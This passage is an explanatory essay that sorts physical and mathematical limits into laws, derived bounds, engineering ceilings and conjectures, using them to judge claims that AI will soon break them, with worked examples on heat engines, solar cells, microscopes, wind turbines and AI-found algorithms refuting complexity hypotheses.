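# Will AI soon break physical limits? How to judge the claim and use it in forecasts

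## Physical limits and the claim that AI will break them

A physical limit is a bound on what any machine, or any machine of a certain kind, can do. For example, an engine can turn only part of its heat into motion, and no signal can outrun light. The study of such limits began about 200 years ago with the French engineer Sadi Carnot's work on steam engines. Some people now expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, to overturn such limits. Others answer that intelligence doesn't change what physics permits. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "breaking a limit" can mean something engineers do fairly often or something that would upend physics.

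### Energy, heat, work and efficiency

Richard Feynman explained energy to his students with a child's toy blocks. In *Conservation of Energy*, a chapter of his physics lectures, a mother leaves her son in a room with 28 indestructible blocks and counts them every evening. One day she finds 26, then notices an open window and two blocks outside. Another day she finds 30, because a visiting friend left some of his own. When the boy hides blocks in a toy box that she may not open, she weighs the box, subtracts its empty weight and divides by the weight of a block. Once she accounts for blocks that were moved, added or hidden, the total is always 28.

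Energy behaves like the mother's total. Physicists have separate formulas for the energy of motion, heat, height, chemical make-up and so on, and the sum changes only when energy enters or leaves. Feynman knew of no exception. In his analogy, when the count comes out too high, a visitor may have added to it. The walls of the room correspond to the accounting boundary, the line drawn around a device to define which energy flows count. An apparent gain often means that something crossed that boundary unnoticed.

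Heat is energy that passes from a hotter thing to a colder one because of the difference in temperature. Work is energy that moves something against a force. In a power station, to use an example from Mississippi State University, heat from a fire turns water into steam, and the steam does work by turning a turbine.

Efficiency is a device's useful energy output divided by its energy input. The U.S. Energy Information Administration puts the human body at under 5% most of the time. When devices are connected in a chain, their efficiencies multiply. Stanford University gives the example of a chain that starts with coal and has steps that are 35%, 90% and 3% efficient, which makes the whole chain about 1% efficient. The total is this low mainly because the last device is only 3% efficient, not because of a physical limit. Replacing that device with one that is 30% efficient would raise the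 total to about 9%.

### Entropy and the second law

A cup of hot coffee never gets hotter by drawing heat from a cool kitchen, although conservation of energy alone would allow it. The reason involves entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with what an observer knows about it.

A pack of cards is the usual illustration, and Herrera-Siklody, in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, uses it too. A new pack lies in one known order. After a thorough shuffle it could lie in any of 52 × 51 × 50 × … × 1 orders, or about 8 × 10⁶⁷. Physicists take the logarithm of the number of arrangements, W, and write

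S = k ln W,

where S is the entropy and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One can also count in bits, by taking the logarithm to base 2. The new pack then scores zero and the shuffled pack about 226, which is roughly how many yes-or-no answers it would take to pin down the order of the cards. Someone who had watched the shuffle and noted every card would need no answers at all. In that sense entropy depends on the observer, and Quanta Magazine's *What Is Entropy?* (2024) accordingly describes it as less a fact about the world than a reflection of our ignorance.

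Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not, on average, decrease. A body that gives up an amount of heat Q at temperature T loses entropy Q/T, and a body that absorbs that heat gains Q divided by its own temperature; NASA teaches the law with this calculation. Suppose a cup of coffee at 350 kelvin (77 °C) gives 1,000 joules to a kitchen at 293 kelvin (20 °C). The coffee loses 2.86 joules per kelvin of entropy and the kitchen gains 3.41, so the total rises by about 0.56. If the same heat flowed from the kitchen to the coffee, the total would fall by 0.56, which the law rules out. The words "on average" matter for systems of a few molecules. They make no practical difference for a cup of coffee, where the chance of so large a drop is one in a number with more than 10²² digits.

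The word "isolated" matters much more, because local drops in entropy are common. A freezer produces them all day. The maths magazine Plus describes an office desk that gets messier every day until a colleague, Owen, tidies it. Tidying lowers the desk's entropy, but Owen burns food and warms the room as he works, so the total entropy of desk, room and Owen rises. Nobody has built the car described in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, which would drive on heat stored in the surrounding air. It would turn heat from one place entirely into motion and change nothing else. Physicists call this a perpetual-motion machine of the second kind, even though it would create no energy.

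### What "superintelligence" and "soon" mean

Definitions of very capable AI differ. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he sets the bar at a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. *The Power of Intelligence* allows a superintelligence arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or any amount of computing power and memory, but defines it as "bound by the physical laws of our universe".

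Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a superintelligence would obey the true laws of physics, but those laws may differ from the ones in today's textbooks. The open questions are how much they differ and whether engineers could use any difference.

Some doubt that the question will ever arise. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) goes further, asking whether the billions being spent on superintelligence are the modern equivalent of arguing for perpetual motion. That comparison is weak without a proof that superintelligence is impossible. Perpetual motion contradicts a stated physical law, but *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post that looks for a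 similar argument against self-improving AI, finds none in mathematics or physics. The post also notes that evolution, which has no intelligence, produced humans from apes.

Here "soon" means within about a decade, by the second half of the 2030s, because most current AI forecasts cover roughly that span. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sees "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. For a limit to be broken in the same decade, the AI would also have to discover something, others would have to check it, and if the claim concerns a device, somebody would have to build it. A claim without a date can never turn out wrong, so it helps to ask for one.

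### Three claims behind one phrase

The boldest claim is that AI will show a law of nature to be false. A law of nature here means a general regularity, such as conservation of energy, that has held in every test so far. The car that runs on warm air would refute one. Robertson (2023), replying in *Physics Today* to readers who had pointed to recent challenges to the second law of thermodynamics, grants that no scientific law is beyond reproach, but asks which second law they mean. Entropy has many forms, and some of them can decrease. Whether an engine can beat Carnot's limit is a separate question, so an experiment that contradicts one statement of the law may not contradict the other.

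A more modest claim is that AI will get around a limit by building a device to which the limit does not apply. For example, a glowing filament gives off most of its energy as invisible infrared at any temperature that tungsten can survive, and better filament-making cannot change that. A light-emitting diode does not rely on heat to produce light, so the filament's limit does not apply to it. Both lamps still conserve energy. Markov's review of the fundamental limits to computation describes how engineers circumvented some of them.

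The mildest claim is that AI will bring technology close to its physical limits without passing any, which can still mean enormous change. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips approaching the physical limit on energy use could increase the computing available for AI by about six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million). Many people would think a machine a thousand times better than today's had broken a limit, especially if they had assumed today's machines were the best possible.

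People easily switch between these claims, often within a conversation. They usually defend the boldest one with examples of the other two, such as aeroplanes, transistors and LEDs. Each of these did something that somebody had called impossible, but none overturned a law of physics.

### Who expects what

The case for expecting AI to break physical laws rests on the history of physics. Extensive observations supported Newton's theory of gravity, but astronomers and physicists later found conditions in which it failed, and Einstein's relativity replaced it. *What could a superintelligent AI do*, a short explainer, uses this example and notes that physics still has open questions. It argues that if a superintelligence found a discrepancy between our theories and how physics works, it might do things we now believe impossible, such as sending signals faster than light.

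Each step is reasonable on its own, but every step is conditional, and the argument depends most on the last one, because finding a discrepancy does not by itself produce a machine. The precedent also gives the argument little support. Relativity left Newton's predictions almost exactly intact for bridges and cannonballs, and it added a speed limit that Newton's physics had lacked, which shows that new physics can also rule things out. A commenter on *What are the limits of superintelligence?* gives a less detailed version of the argument, saying that an AI might "work around them with something exotic and weird". That is hard to refute, mainly because it names no mechanism.

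A writer who signs as Ted argues the opposite in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, a system built for one task; AGI is artificial general intelligence.) Ted asks to what extent humans can forecast the impacts of a superintelligence, and answers that physics makes some forecasting possible because the laws that constrain us will also constrain the AI. It will need an energy industry and a source of energy, and its heat engines will face Carnot's limit like ours. Ted allows that it may reach a more refined physics but thinks it "very likely won't overturn laws already known". Ted therefore concludes that its inventions may look familiar rather than alien.

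Ted's evidence comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game in under 24 hours without studying any human play and became far stronger than any person. Yet it rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries, and it still lost 24 of 1,200 games to the program Stockfish. Ted also estimates, from ratings rather than actual games, that a grandmaster would beat AlphaZero if it started without its queen. Ted puts its rating at about 3,500 and subtracts some 2,000 points, 200 for each pawn the queen is worth, which leaves it well below a grandmaster's 2,500.

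Replies to the post disputed its use of chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in richer and less well-understood domains. He argued that no superintelligence could beat a short program at noughts and crosses, but 21st-century Russia could defeat the whole 11th-century world with tanks. Another commenter doubted this and asked how 200 people with modern knowledge and no equipment would fare. Others noted that in go, which has more room for strategy than chess, programs found openings that experts had thought bad and that humans have since adopted. One cited living cells as working nanotechnology of a kind that people once thought physically impossible.

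These are good objections to Ted's second conclusion, that the inventions will look familiar, but they barely weaken his first, that known physical laws will hold. Tanks would astonish an 11th-century army, yet they obey conservation of energy. But chess cannot prove the first conclusion, because AlphaZero started with the complete rules of its game, whereas nobody has the complete rules of nature. The thread doesn't address this difference. The case for the first conclusion has to rest on how well people have tested the known laws.

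Several people close to the AI industry agree with Ted about the physics. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, repeats Amodei's remark that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". The programmer and entrepreneur George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, recalls a novel in which an AI takes off because it discovers the "correlation effect", a quantum trick for manipulating matter. Hotz replies that no such effect exists and that machines are subject to the same laws as everyone else. Much of the essay is about delays, such as suppliers shipping the wrong part, a boat from China taking three weeks, and a chip taking three months to make. Such delays are relevant to how soon something could happen, but they aren't evidence about what physics allows. Hotz's example of the impossible, turning lead into gold, is also questionable,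 because nuclear reactions can do it in trace amounts and at enormous cost, though chemistry can't.

### The exchange between Fong and Sandberg

In an online exchange in July 2026, Danielle Fong, co-founder of the compressed-air storage company LightSail Energy, said she wanted to break the Carnot and Landauer limits. The Carnot limit is the largest share of heat that an engine operating between two fixed temperatures can turn into work. The Landauer limit is the least heat released when one bit of information is erased at a given temperature. Anders Sandberg replied with the more modest claim that limits are often circumvented. Sandberg is open to large ambitions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about a planned book, *Grand Futures*, he described trying to work out what the universe would allow a mature civilisation to do.

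Breaking a physical limit is different from circumventing it. An engine that beat the Carnot limit between its two temperatures would violate the second law of thermodynamics. But someone who wants more electricity from a fuel can avoid using a heat engine, and someone who wants more computing from a joule can look for ways to erase less information. Either approach would give Fong much of what an energy entrepreneur could want from a broken limit, without violating any physical law.

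### Questions to ask of any such claim

The order matters, because an early answer often makes the later questions unnecessary.

1. What kind of limit is it: a law of nature, a bound that someone derived from such laws with added assumptions, a ceiling set by present engineering, or a mathematical conjecture?
2. Where does the accounting boundary lie, and do the energy and the entropy both balance across it?
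3. Does the device rely on knowledge to do the work of energy, and if so, what does it cost to gather, store and erase that knowledge?
4. How far is the best present technology from the limit?
5. If the claim needs new physics, would the new effect have to show up under conditions that experimenters have already checked?
6. What has AI achieved in physics so far, and was any of it a result of this kind?
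7. How probable is it that the limit falls by the stated date?
8. What would change in a forecast of AI progress if the limit held, and what if it fell?

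## Telling a law of nature from weaker kinds of limit

A quick way to classify a limit is to ask what would have to be false for it not to hold. The answer may be a regularity that experimenters have checked for centuries, an assumption about how somebody will build a machine, or an unproven mathematical conjecture.

### Four kinds of limit

A law of nature, such as conservation of energy, rests on measurements that could have contradicted it. To break such a law, somebody would need a contradictory observation that other laboratories can repeat. Any replacement would still have to give the same answers wherever the old law worked.

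A derived bound is a limit proved from laws of nature and assumptions about the device. The Carnot limit is one, because it assumes an engine that runs on heat between two fixed temperatures. If the proof is sound, a machine can exceed the bound only if a law is false or the machine doesn't fit the assumptions. Reports of "broken" limits nearly always involve a machine that doesn't fit the assumptions.

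An engineering ceiling comes from present materials, designs or costs. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) gives an example involving perovskites, a family of crystals used in new solar cells. One type of perovskite film needs both iodine and bromine, but the two tend to separate in the light, and the cell's voltage drops. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences added a molecule that holds them in place, and their cell kept 90% of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. This improvement didn't require any law or theorem to be false.

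A conjectured limit is a mathematical limit that experts widely believe but have never proved. The main evidence for it is that people have looked hard for a way past it and failed. Breaking it takes a proof or a faster algorithm and doesn't require laboratory work.

Laws of nature are easy to confuse with weaker kinds of limit. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, lists many limits and holds that none of them is "surpassable by adding intelligence". The list includes the speed of light, Landauer's lower bound on the energy used in computing, a theorem about computer programs, and P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Raye does write "if P≠NP", but the essay gives that "if" too little weight, because a conjecture can be disproved by reasoning alone.

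### Solar cells with more than one layer

In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated how much of the energy in sunlight a solar cell with a single junction could turn into electricity. A junction is the boundary where the cell separates electric charges. Each semiconductor has a band gap, the least energy a particle of light (a photon) needs to free an electron. Silicon's band gap is about 1.1 electronvolts, so an infrared photon of 0.9 electronvolts passes through without effect. A green photon of 2.3 electronvolts frees one electron, but the 1.2 electronvolts above the gap turn into heat.

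A material with a smaller band gap absorbs more photons but yields less energy from each, and a larger gap does the reverse. A cell that absorbs light must also emit some, which loses a little more energy. The best compromise is a gap of about 1.34 electronvolts, which gives the Shockley-Queisser limit of about 33.7% efficiency in ordinary sunlight.

The calculation assumes one junction, one freed electron per photon and no lenses or mirrors to concentrate the light. The first assumption doesn't apply to stacked cells, which have more than one junction. A top layer with a gap of, say, 1.7 electronvolts absorbs the visible light and lets the infrared through to a silicon layer below. The green photon then loses 0.6 electronvolts as heat instead of 1.2. As of July 2026, the record for this kind of two-layer cell was 35.5% (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem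 solar cell*). More expensive three-layer cells had passed 33.7% more than a decade earlier.

Such results produce headlines like Forschung und Wissen's *Neue Solarzelle durchbricht physikalische Grenze von Silizium* ("New solar cell breaks through silicon's physical limit"). That limit applies to cells made of silicon alone, and the new cell has a layer of perovskite on top. The same kind of calculation also gives limits for stacked cells. In ordinary sunlight, two layers can reach an efficiency of about 45%, and an unlimited number of layers about 68%. Concentrating the light as far as optics allows raises the unlimited-layer figure to about 87%.

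A higher bound doesn't guarantee a better cell. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' two-layer cell, made of perovskite over an organic material, has a certified efficiency of 28.04%. The best cell with a single silicon junction is slightly better, at 28.29% (Bellini, 2026, *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*). But plain silicon's own bound is only about 29.4%, because its band gap isn't ideal and its electrons lose energy in collisions with one another. Whether a human or an AI designs the cell, plain silicon can gain only about one more percentage point, while two-layer cells can gain nearly ten.

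### Microscopes that switch molecules on and off

Ernst Abbe found in 1873 that a light microscope blurs together any two points closer than about

d = λ / (2 NA),

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Green light of 550 nanometres and an excellent lens with an aperture of 1.4 give 196 nanometres. Most bacteria are larger than that, but most viruses and all single proteins are smaller.

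The blur arises because light is a wave, so even a perfect lens spreads the light from one point into a spot about d wide. Two overlapping spots look like one, but they overlap in the image only if both points shine at the same time. Microscopists learned to drop that assumption by labeling the sample with fluorescent molecules and keeping most of them dark at any moment. Eric Betzig, Stefan Hell and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

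In Hell's method, one laser beam makes the molecules glow and a second, ring-shaped beam switches them off everywhere except near the centre of the ring. The width of the glowing patch shrinks to

d / √(1 + I/Iₛ),

where I is the intensity of the second beam and Iₛ is the intensity that switches off about half the molecules. When I is 99 times Iₛ, the patch is ten times narrower than Abbe's limit, or about 20 nanometres. The microscope then scans this patch across the sample.

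Betzig's method lights up a few scattered molecules at a time. Each still makes a spot about 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can locate the centre of a lone spot far more precisely. The error falls with the square root of the number of photons, so with 1,000 photons from one molecule the computer can locate it to about 3 nanometres. After thousands of rounds, it plots all the centres in a single picture.

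Light diffracts in these microscopes just as Abbe described. Getting the extra detail requires stronger light or longer exposures, which can bleach the molecules and harm living cells. The method also requires controlling the thing being observed, so it doesn't work for telescopes, since astronomers cannot switch stars on and off.

### Wind turbines in ducts

A wind turbine takes energy from the air by slowing it down. The more it slows the air, the more energy it gets from each kilogram, but the more air flows around the rotor instead of through it. Albert Betz worked out the best compromise in a paper of 1920. Suppose the wind arrives at speed v and leaves, well behind the rotor, at speed xv. Conservation of momentum and energy then require the air to cross the rotor at the average of the two speeds. The rotor's share of the power in the wind that would otherwise cross its area is

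½ (1 + x)(1 − x²).

This share peaks at 16/27, or about 59%, when x is one third. A wind of 10 metres per second carries about 600 watts per square metre, so an ideal rotor can extract at most about 356 watts per square metre.

Some turbines have a duct around the rotor that widens towards the back. The duct lowers the pressure behind the rotor, which draws more air through it, and the turbine can then produce more than 16/27 of the power the wind would carry across the rotor's area. Betz assumed a bare rotor in open wind, so his proof doesn't cover turbines with ducts.

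But the duct also stands in the wind, so its area matters too. Suppose a rotor of 10 square metres sits in a duct that is 20 square metres at its widest, and delivers 90% of the wind power for the rotor's area. That is 45% of the wind power for the whole machine's area, about what a good bare rotor of 20 square metres would deliver. Betz's limit of 16/27 does not strictly apply to ducted machines, whichever area is used, and they need their own calculation. But the comparison with a bare rotor of the same total size shows that the 90% figure is unremarkable. A duct may still be worth buying if it costs less than longer blades.

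### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems refuted several conjectured limits on how many steps a calculation needs. The best known concerns a problem called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains it with switches. The problem is to find out whether the switches can be set to satisfy every rule on a list. Each rule gives a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its given position. There are 2ⁿ ways to set n switches, which is about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

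Some methods are faster than trying every setting. By August 2026 the best general method took about 1.307ⁿ steps for n switches, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record. For 100 switches, that cuts the work from about 10³⁰ steps to 4 × 10¹¹, but each further switch still multiplies the work by 1.307. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that some such multiplication is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that there is a constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. A stronger version is that, as the rules get longer, trying every setting becomes almost the best possible method.

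Both versions are false. Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow writes with Bill Gasarch. Apart from less important factors, its running time is 2 raised to the power

C n log log n / √(log n),

where C is a fixed number. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, so it eventually drops below cn for any c. The algorithm works for rules of any fixed length, and so it refutes the stronger version too. OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

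Anthropic reached the same conclusion separately. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. Within weeks, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page elementary proof, as reported in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). The main ideas were their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively to explore them.

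The fraction in the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. Even if C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the new algorithm would overtake the old 1.307ⁿ only beyond about 10¹⁶⁸ switches. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, gives a far larger threshold, saying that OpenAI's algorithm runs an exhaustive search below 10 to the power 10²⁵ variables. Recht got that figure by asking ChatGPT, but with either threshold, the algorithm won't make anyone's scheduling software faster. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables. Whether P equals NP also remains open.

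### Two hypotheses about everyday problems

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, such as the towns on a road map, and textbook methods take about n³ steps. Two hypotheses held that no algorithm could lower the exponents 2 and 3 by any fixed amount, however small.

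*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude found the algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean. There is again no practical gain for now. For a billion numbers, n¹·⁹⁹⁹² is less than 2% below n², and this comparison leaves out constant factors described in the paper as "enormous".

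The way the algorithm works resembles what happened with the solar cells. Earlier researchers had shown that a fast method for a problem about triangles in networks would also give fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and they took this as a sign that the triangle problem was hard. The triangle problem amounts to calculating selected entries in the product of two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). Any method that writes out a whole product with N rows and N columns needs at least N² steps, because it has N² entries to write. The new algorithm needs fewer than N² steps because it skips the parts of the calculation that lead only to unwanted entries.

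Researchers had also proved that some types of algorithm could not beat n² or n³. For example, a shortest-path algorithm that only compares the lengths of paths needs on the order of n³ steps. Those theorems are still true, but they don't cover the new method, which removes the lengths from the problem and then counts triangles by multiplying whole numbers.

### Why experts believed the hypotheses

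Nobody had proved any of these hypotheses, and the experts knew it. In the university course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) points to more than 50 years of research in which the best algorithms for 3-SAT and similar problems barely improved on brute force. Beame calls it a "reasonable stronger conjecture" that the problems are that hard.

Gasarch wrote down the reasons at about the same time and published them after the refutations, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One was that many people had tried and failed, which Gasarch noted is not mathematical evidence, and another was "just my opinion". Gasarch regretted the lack of a theorem like the one that supports P ≠ NP. That theorem shows that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

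Round numbers may also have helped. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Gasarch recalls a version of the travelling salesman problem for which a 1976 method guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Some people thought 1.5 was the best possible, partly because it is what Gasarch calls a "pretty number". In 2020 three researchers improved it by 1 part in 10³⁶, and nobody believes the new number is the true limit. The exponents 2 and 3 are just as pretty, and Gasarch now suggests replacing them with 1.5 and 2.5 until an AI beats those.

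Fortnow's earlier view is a useful check on how well experts can judge such things. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow granted that nobody could be fully confident in the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis or in the Unique Games Conjecture, but thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them in the near future. Ten years later, AI disproved the first and proved the second. Fortnow discusses the OpenAI release that included the proof in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026), and notes that AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received.

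### What the refutations imply for tested laws

Even if AI can overturn in a month what experts had believed for decades, that is little reason to think conservation of energy may be next, because the two beliefs rest on different evidence. People believed the hypotheses mainly because clever researchers had failed to find a faster algorithm, and a cleverer searcher weakens that kind of evidence. When physicists measure the energy before and after a collision, the result does not depend on how clever they are. The case for conservation of energy also includes inventors' centuries of failed attempts to build perpetual-motion machines, but it would be almost as strong without them.

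A model can refute a claim that no faster algorithm exists by writing one, and a proof checker can confirm the result the same day, but refuting a law of nature requires an observation. The new algorithms also don't change the physics of computers. They reduce the number of steps in very large calculations, but each step still needs as much energy as before.

The refutations are a reason to trust other conjectured limits less. They may also be a reason to recheck the assumptions behind derived bounds, because in the shortest-paths result an AI got past a proved restriction by using a method the proof did not cover. An AI that is good at finding such gaps could find many more devices like the stacked solar cell.

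### A limit that somebody has proved

Mathematics also has limits that no algorithm will ever pass. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, one could write a program D that takes any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running for ever if H returns "stops" and stopping if H returns "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, whatever H returns about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

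A superintelligence can't find an H that everyone else has missed, because the argument covers every possible program. The Exponential Time Hypothesis makes a claim of similar scope, but no one has found such an argument for it.

Even so, the theorem rules out less than people often think. Raye infers from a close relative, Rice's theorem, that in general one cannot tell what a program will do without running it. This is true of any single method that must work on all programs, but people and AI systems regularly prove what particular programs will do. Turing's proof also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2ᵇ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Checking this is logically possible, though hopeless in practice for any ordinary computer.

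### The examples compared

| Limit | Kind | Main assumptions | Status in December 2026 | What it would take to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation of energy | Law of nature | None about the device | Has held in every test | A repeatable observation that contradicts it |
| Best plain silicon solar cell, 28.29% | Engineering ceiling | Present materials and manufacturing | Record of September 2026 | Better manufacturing, up to silicon's bound of about 29.4% |
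| Shockley-Queisser limit, about 33.7% | Derived bound | One junction, one electron per photon, ordinary sunlight | Holds for such cells; a two-layer cell has reached 35.5% | More layers, which have higher bounds of their own |
| Diffraction limit, about 200 nanometres | Derived bound | All points shine at once | Holds for ordinary light microscopes | Molecules that the observer can switch on and off |
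| Betz limit, 16/27 of the wind's power | Derived bound | A bare rotor in open wind | Holds for bare rotors | A duct, though the gain mostly vanishes once its area counts |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Conjectured limit | None; it covered all algorithms | False | A faster algorithm, which OpenAI and Anthropic each found |
| 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses | Conjectured limits | None; they covered all algorithms | False; exponents now 1.9992 and 2.9995 | A faster algorithm, which Claude found |
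| P ≠ NP | Conjectured limit | None; it covers all algorithms | Open | A fast algorithm for 3-SAT, if one exists |
| Undecidability of the halting problem | Proved theorem | One program for all cases, unlimited memory | Proved in 1936 | Impossible as stated; particular programs are often manageable |

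## Checking a claim to beat the Carnot limit

The proof of the Carnot limit is only a few lines long, and anyone who knows it can usually find the line that a claimed exception doesn't satisfy.

### Deriving the limit

A heat engine takes heat Qh from a hot source at temperature Th, turns some of it into work W, and gives the rest, Qc, to something colder at temperature Tc, such as the outside air. All temperatures are in kelvin. At the end of each cycle the engine is back in its starting state, so its own energy and entropy are unchanged. Conservation of energy then gives

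W = Qh − Qc.

The hot source has lost entropy Qh/Th, and the air has gained Qc/Tc. Since the second law doesn't allow the total to fall, Qc/Tc must be at least as large as Qh/Th. The engine therefore has to give up at least Qh × Tc/Th as heat, and its efficiency, W/Qh, is at most

1 − Tc/Th.

If an engine draws 1,000 joules of heat per cycle from a source at 600 kelvin, the source loses 1.67 joules per kelvin of entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the engine must pass at least 500 joules to the surrounding air, at 300 kelvin, which leaves at most 500 joules of work. If an inventor reports 600 joules of work, the claim implies that the air receives only 400 joules and gains 1.33 joules per kelvin, so total entropy would fall by 0.33 joules per kelvin in every cycle.

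Carnot derived the limit in 1824, before anyone had defined entropy, by imagining two engines connected together. An ideal engine can run in reverse, as a heat pump that uses work to move heat from cold to hot. Suppose the inventor's engine takes 1,000 joules of heat from the hot source, gives 400 to the air, and uses the other 600 as work to drive an ideal engine in reverse. The ideal engine draws 600 joules of heat from the air, adds the 600 joules of work, and delivers 1,200 joules to the hot source. Overall, 200 joules of heat have moved from the cold air to the hot source without any outside work.

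The inventor could also use only 500 of the 600 joules to drive an ideal heat pump, which would put 1,000 joules back into the hot source. The other 100 joules would be work made entirely from the heat of the air, as in the impossible car that runs on warm air. Any heat pump with more than 83% of the ideal performance would produce a surplus, so a true 60% engine would be easy to demonstrate.

The proof doesn't depend on how the engine is built, so it also covers designs nobody has thought of yet, including any an AI might produce. But it assumes that the energy arrives as heat, that the source and the surroundings each have a single temperature, and that the engine ends every cycle in the same state it started in.

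### A modern gas power station

In the most efficient gas power stations, burning gas drives one turbine, and the hot exhaust then boils water to drive a second. The burning gas enters the first turbine at roughly 1,870 kelvin (1,600 °C). With surroundings at 300 kelvin, the Carnot limit is 1 − 300/1,870, or 84%.

Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* gives the record efficiency as 64.18%, which Siemens Energy achieved at the Keadby 2 station in North Lincolnshire in May 2024. Modern Power Systems reports that the figure comes from tests at the station, corrected to standard air conditions and evaluated by outside companies.

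In an earlier Siemens design, adding a steam turbine was meant to raise output from 400 megawatts to 600, according to *Efficiency record of combined cycle power plant* (2011). That station, at Irsching in Bavaria, reached an efficiency of 60.75%, so the gas turbine alone would have reached only about 40%. The Carnot limit still holds when a second engine is added, because Carnot's proof applies to the pair as a single engine between the burning gas and the surroundings.

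The record rose by 3.4 percentage points in the 13 years from Irsching to Keadby. In between, two stations with GE turbines reached 62.22% in 2016, at Bouchain in France, and 63.08% in 2018. The 2016 figure is net, so it excludes the electricity used by the station's own pumps and fans, while the 2018 figure is gross and includes it. Part of the apparent gain between the two may come from this difference.

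The remaining gap of 20 points exaggerates the room for improvement, because not all the heat is added at 1,870 kelvin. The station compresses its air before burning the gas, and compression warms the air. Suppose the air starts at 800 kelvin and the flame heats it steadily to 1,870. The average temperature to use in the entropy calculation is then (1,870 − 800) / ln(1,870/800), or about 1,260 kelvin, and the limit falls to 76%. Under these assumptions, a perfect station would get about 18% more electricity from the same gas than Keadby does. That margin matters for any forecast of AI progress that relies on better engines. Hotter gas would raise the limit, but the turbine has to withstand it. *GE Turbine Powers French Plant That Guinness Calls ‘World’s Most Efficient’* reports that the Bouchain turbine already runs close to the melting point of steel.

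### Why useful engines stay below the limit

An engine reaches the Carnot limit only if it creates no entropy. But heat flows at a useful rate only when there is a noticeable temperature difference, and every such flow creates entropy. To avoid this, the engine's working fluid would have to be almost exactly as hot as the source while taking in heat, and almost exactly as cold as the surroundings while giving it up. The heat would then flow so slowly that a cycle would take forever, and the power, which is work divided by time, would be zero.

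This argument leaves open whether a clever design could avoid the problem. Shiraishi, Saito and Tasaki (2016), in *Universal trade-off relation between power and efficiency for heat engines*, closed off most of the possibilities with a proof. They first showed that moving heat quickly always creates entropy. If a cycle lasts a time τ and creates entropy ΔS, then

(Qh + Qc)² ≤ τ Θ ΔS,

where Θ depends on the engine. It grows with the engine's size and with how strongly the engine exchanges heat with its surroundings, but it is always finite. Moving the same heat in half the time therefore at least doubles the minimum entropy.

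The rest is algebra. The entropy created in a cycle equals (ηC − η) Qh/Tc, where η is the engine's efficiency and ηC is the Carnot limit. Putting this into the inequality, and using the fact that Qh is no larger than Qh + Qc, gives

W/τ ≤ (Θ/Tc) η (ηC − η).

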